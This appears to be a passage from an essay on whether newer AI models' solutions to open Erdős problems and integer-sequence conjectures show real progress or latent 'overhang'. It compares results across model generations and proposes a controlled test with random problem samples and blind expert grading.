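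To tell whether older models would have failed where a newer one succeeded, we have to test both on the same problems. Two such comparisons gave different results. In one, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried a random 100 of the integer-sequence conjectures, with $200 for each, and resolved 43 to 44 percent, only a few percentage points more than the previous generation. On problems of this kind, most of what the newer models could do was already possible in May.

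GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none of the 68 leading Erdős problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget. One of them, problem 74, asks whether an infinite graph can need infinitely many colours even though every finite piece is close to needing only two. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that it could, however close the pieces are. Astra showed that if the pieces are close enough, three colours always suffice for the whole graph.

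Two successes against none were probably not luck, because Astra also solved the same problems every time Adamczewski and Bloom ran it on them outside the benchmark. Including the benchmark run, it solved problem 74 in six out of six attempts, once for only $47, and the other problem in four out of four. Its argument for problem 74 is elementary, so formalisation was probably not what stopped the older models. They didn't find the argument even though they were given the problem and a large enough budget to find it.

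With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more of the 68. One was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if all their subsets have different sums. Astra's cheapest disproof cost $405. All this shows rapid progress between May and September. It supports Douglas only in the limited sense that, for each new model, there are problems it has not yet been tried on.

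### A clean test

In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Terence Tao complained that in the evidence on AI and mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". A clean test of the overhang claim would fix the model, the problems and the rules before the first run. The model should be one that existed in May 2026, such as GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview, with no later training and no access to the web.

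The problems should be a random sample of those open on 19 May, the day before OpenAI's announcement, including any solved since then. Leaving out the solved ones would repeat the survivor problem, and they can be included because an older model cannot have learned their solutions in training. The sample should contain both famous and obscure problems, with separate results for each group. The prompts should not reveal whether a conjecture is true, and the report should list every attempt and its cost.

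Grading with Lean alone would miss proofs like the unit distance disproof. A project called First Proof offers a model for grading them. In its second round, thirty expert referees judged 39 AI-written solutions to ten problems without knowing which system had written them, and seven problems received at least one passing grade. The organisers chose problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, so the test doesn't measure overhang, but the same refereeing would work for open problems.

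A smaller experiment, giving GPT-5.5 the ten problems that Astra solved in August and the same $2,000 for each, would separate overhang from progress more quickly. These problems again have known solutions, so the success rate would not apply to other problems. But each one that GPT-5.5 solved would be a discovery that could have been made since April.

The full test would not be expensive by industry standards. Bloom's catalogue had 652 open problems in August. One attempt at each, at $300, would cost at most about $196,000, less than the $220,000 of computing used for all of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could run the test on that model, but running it on Mythos Preview would be up to Anthropic.
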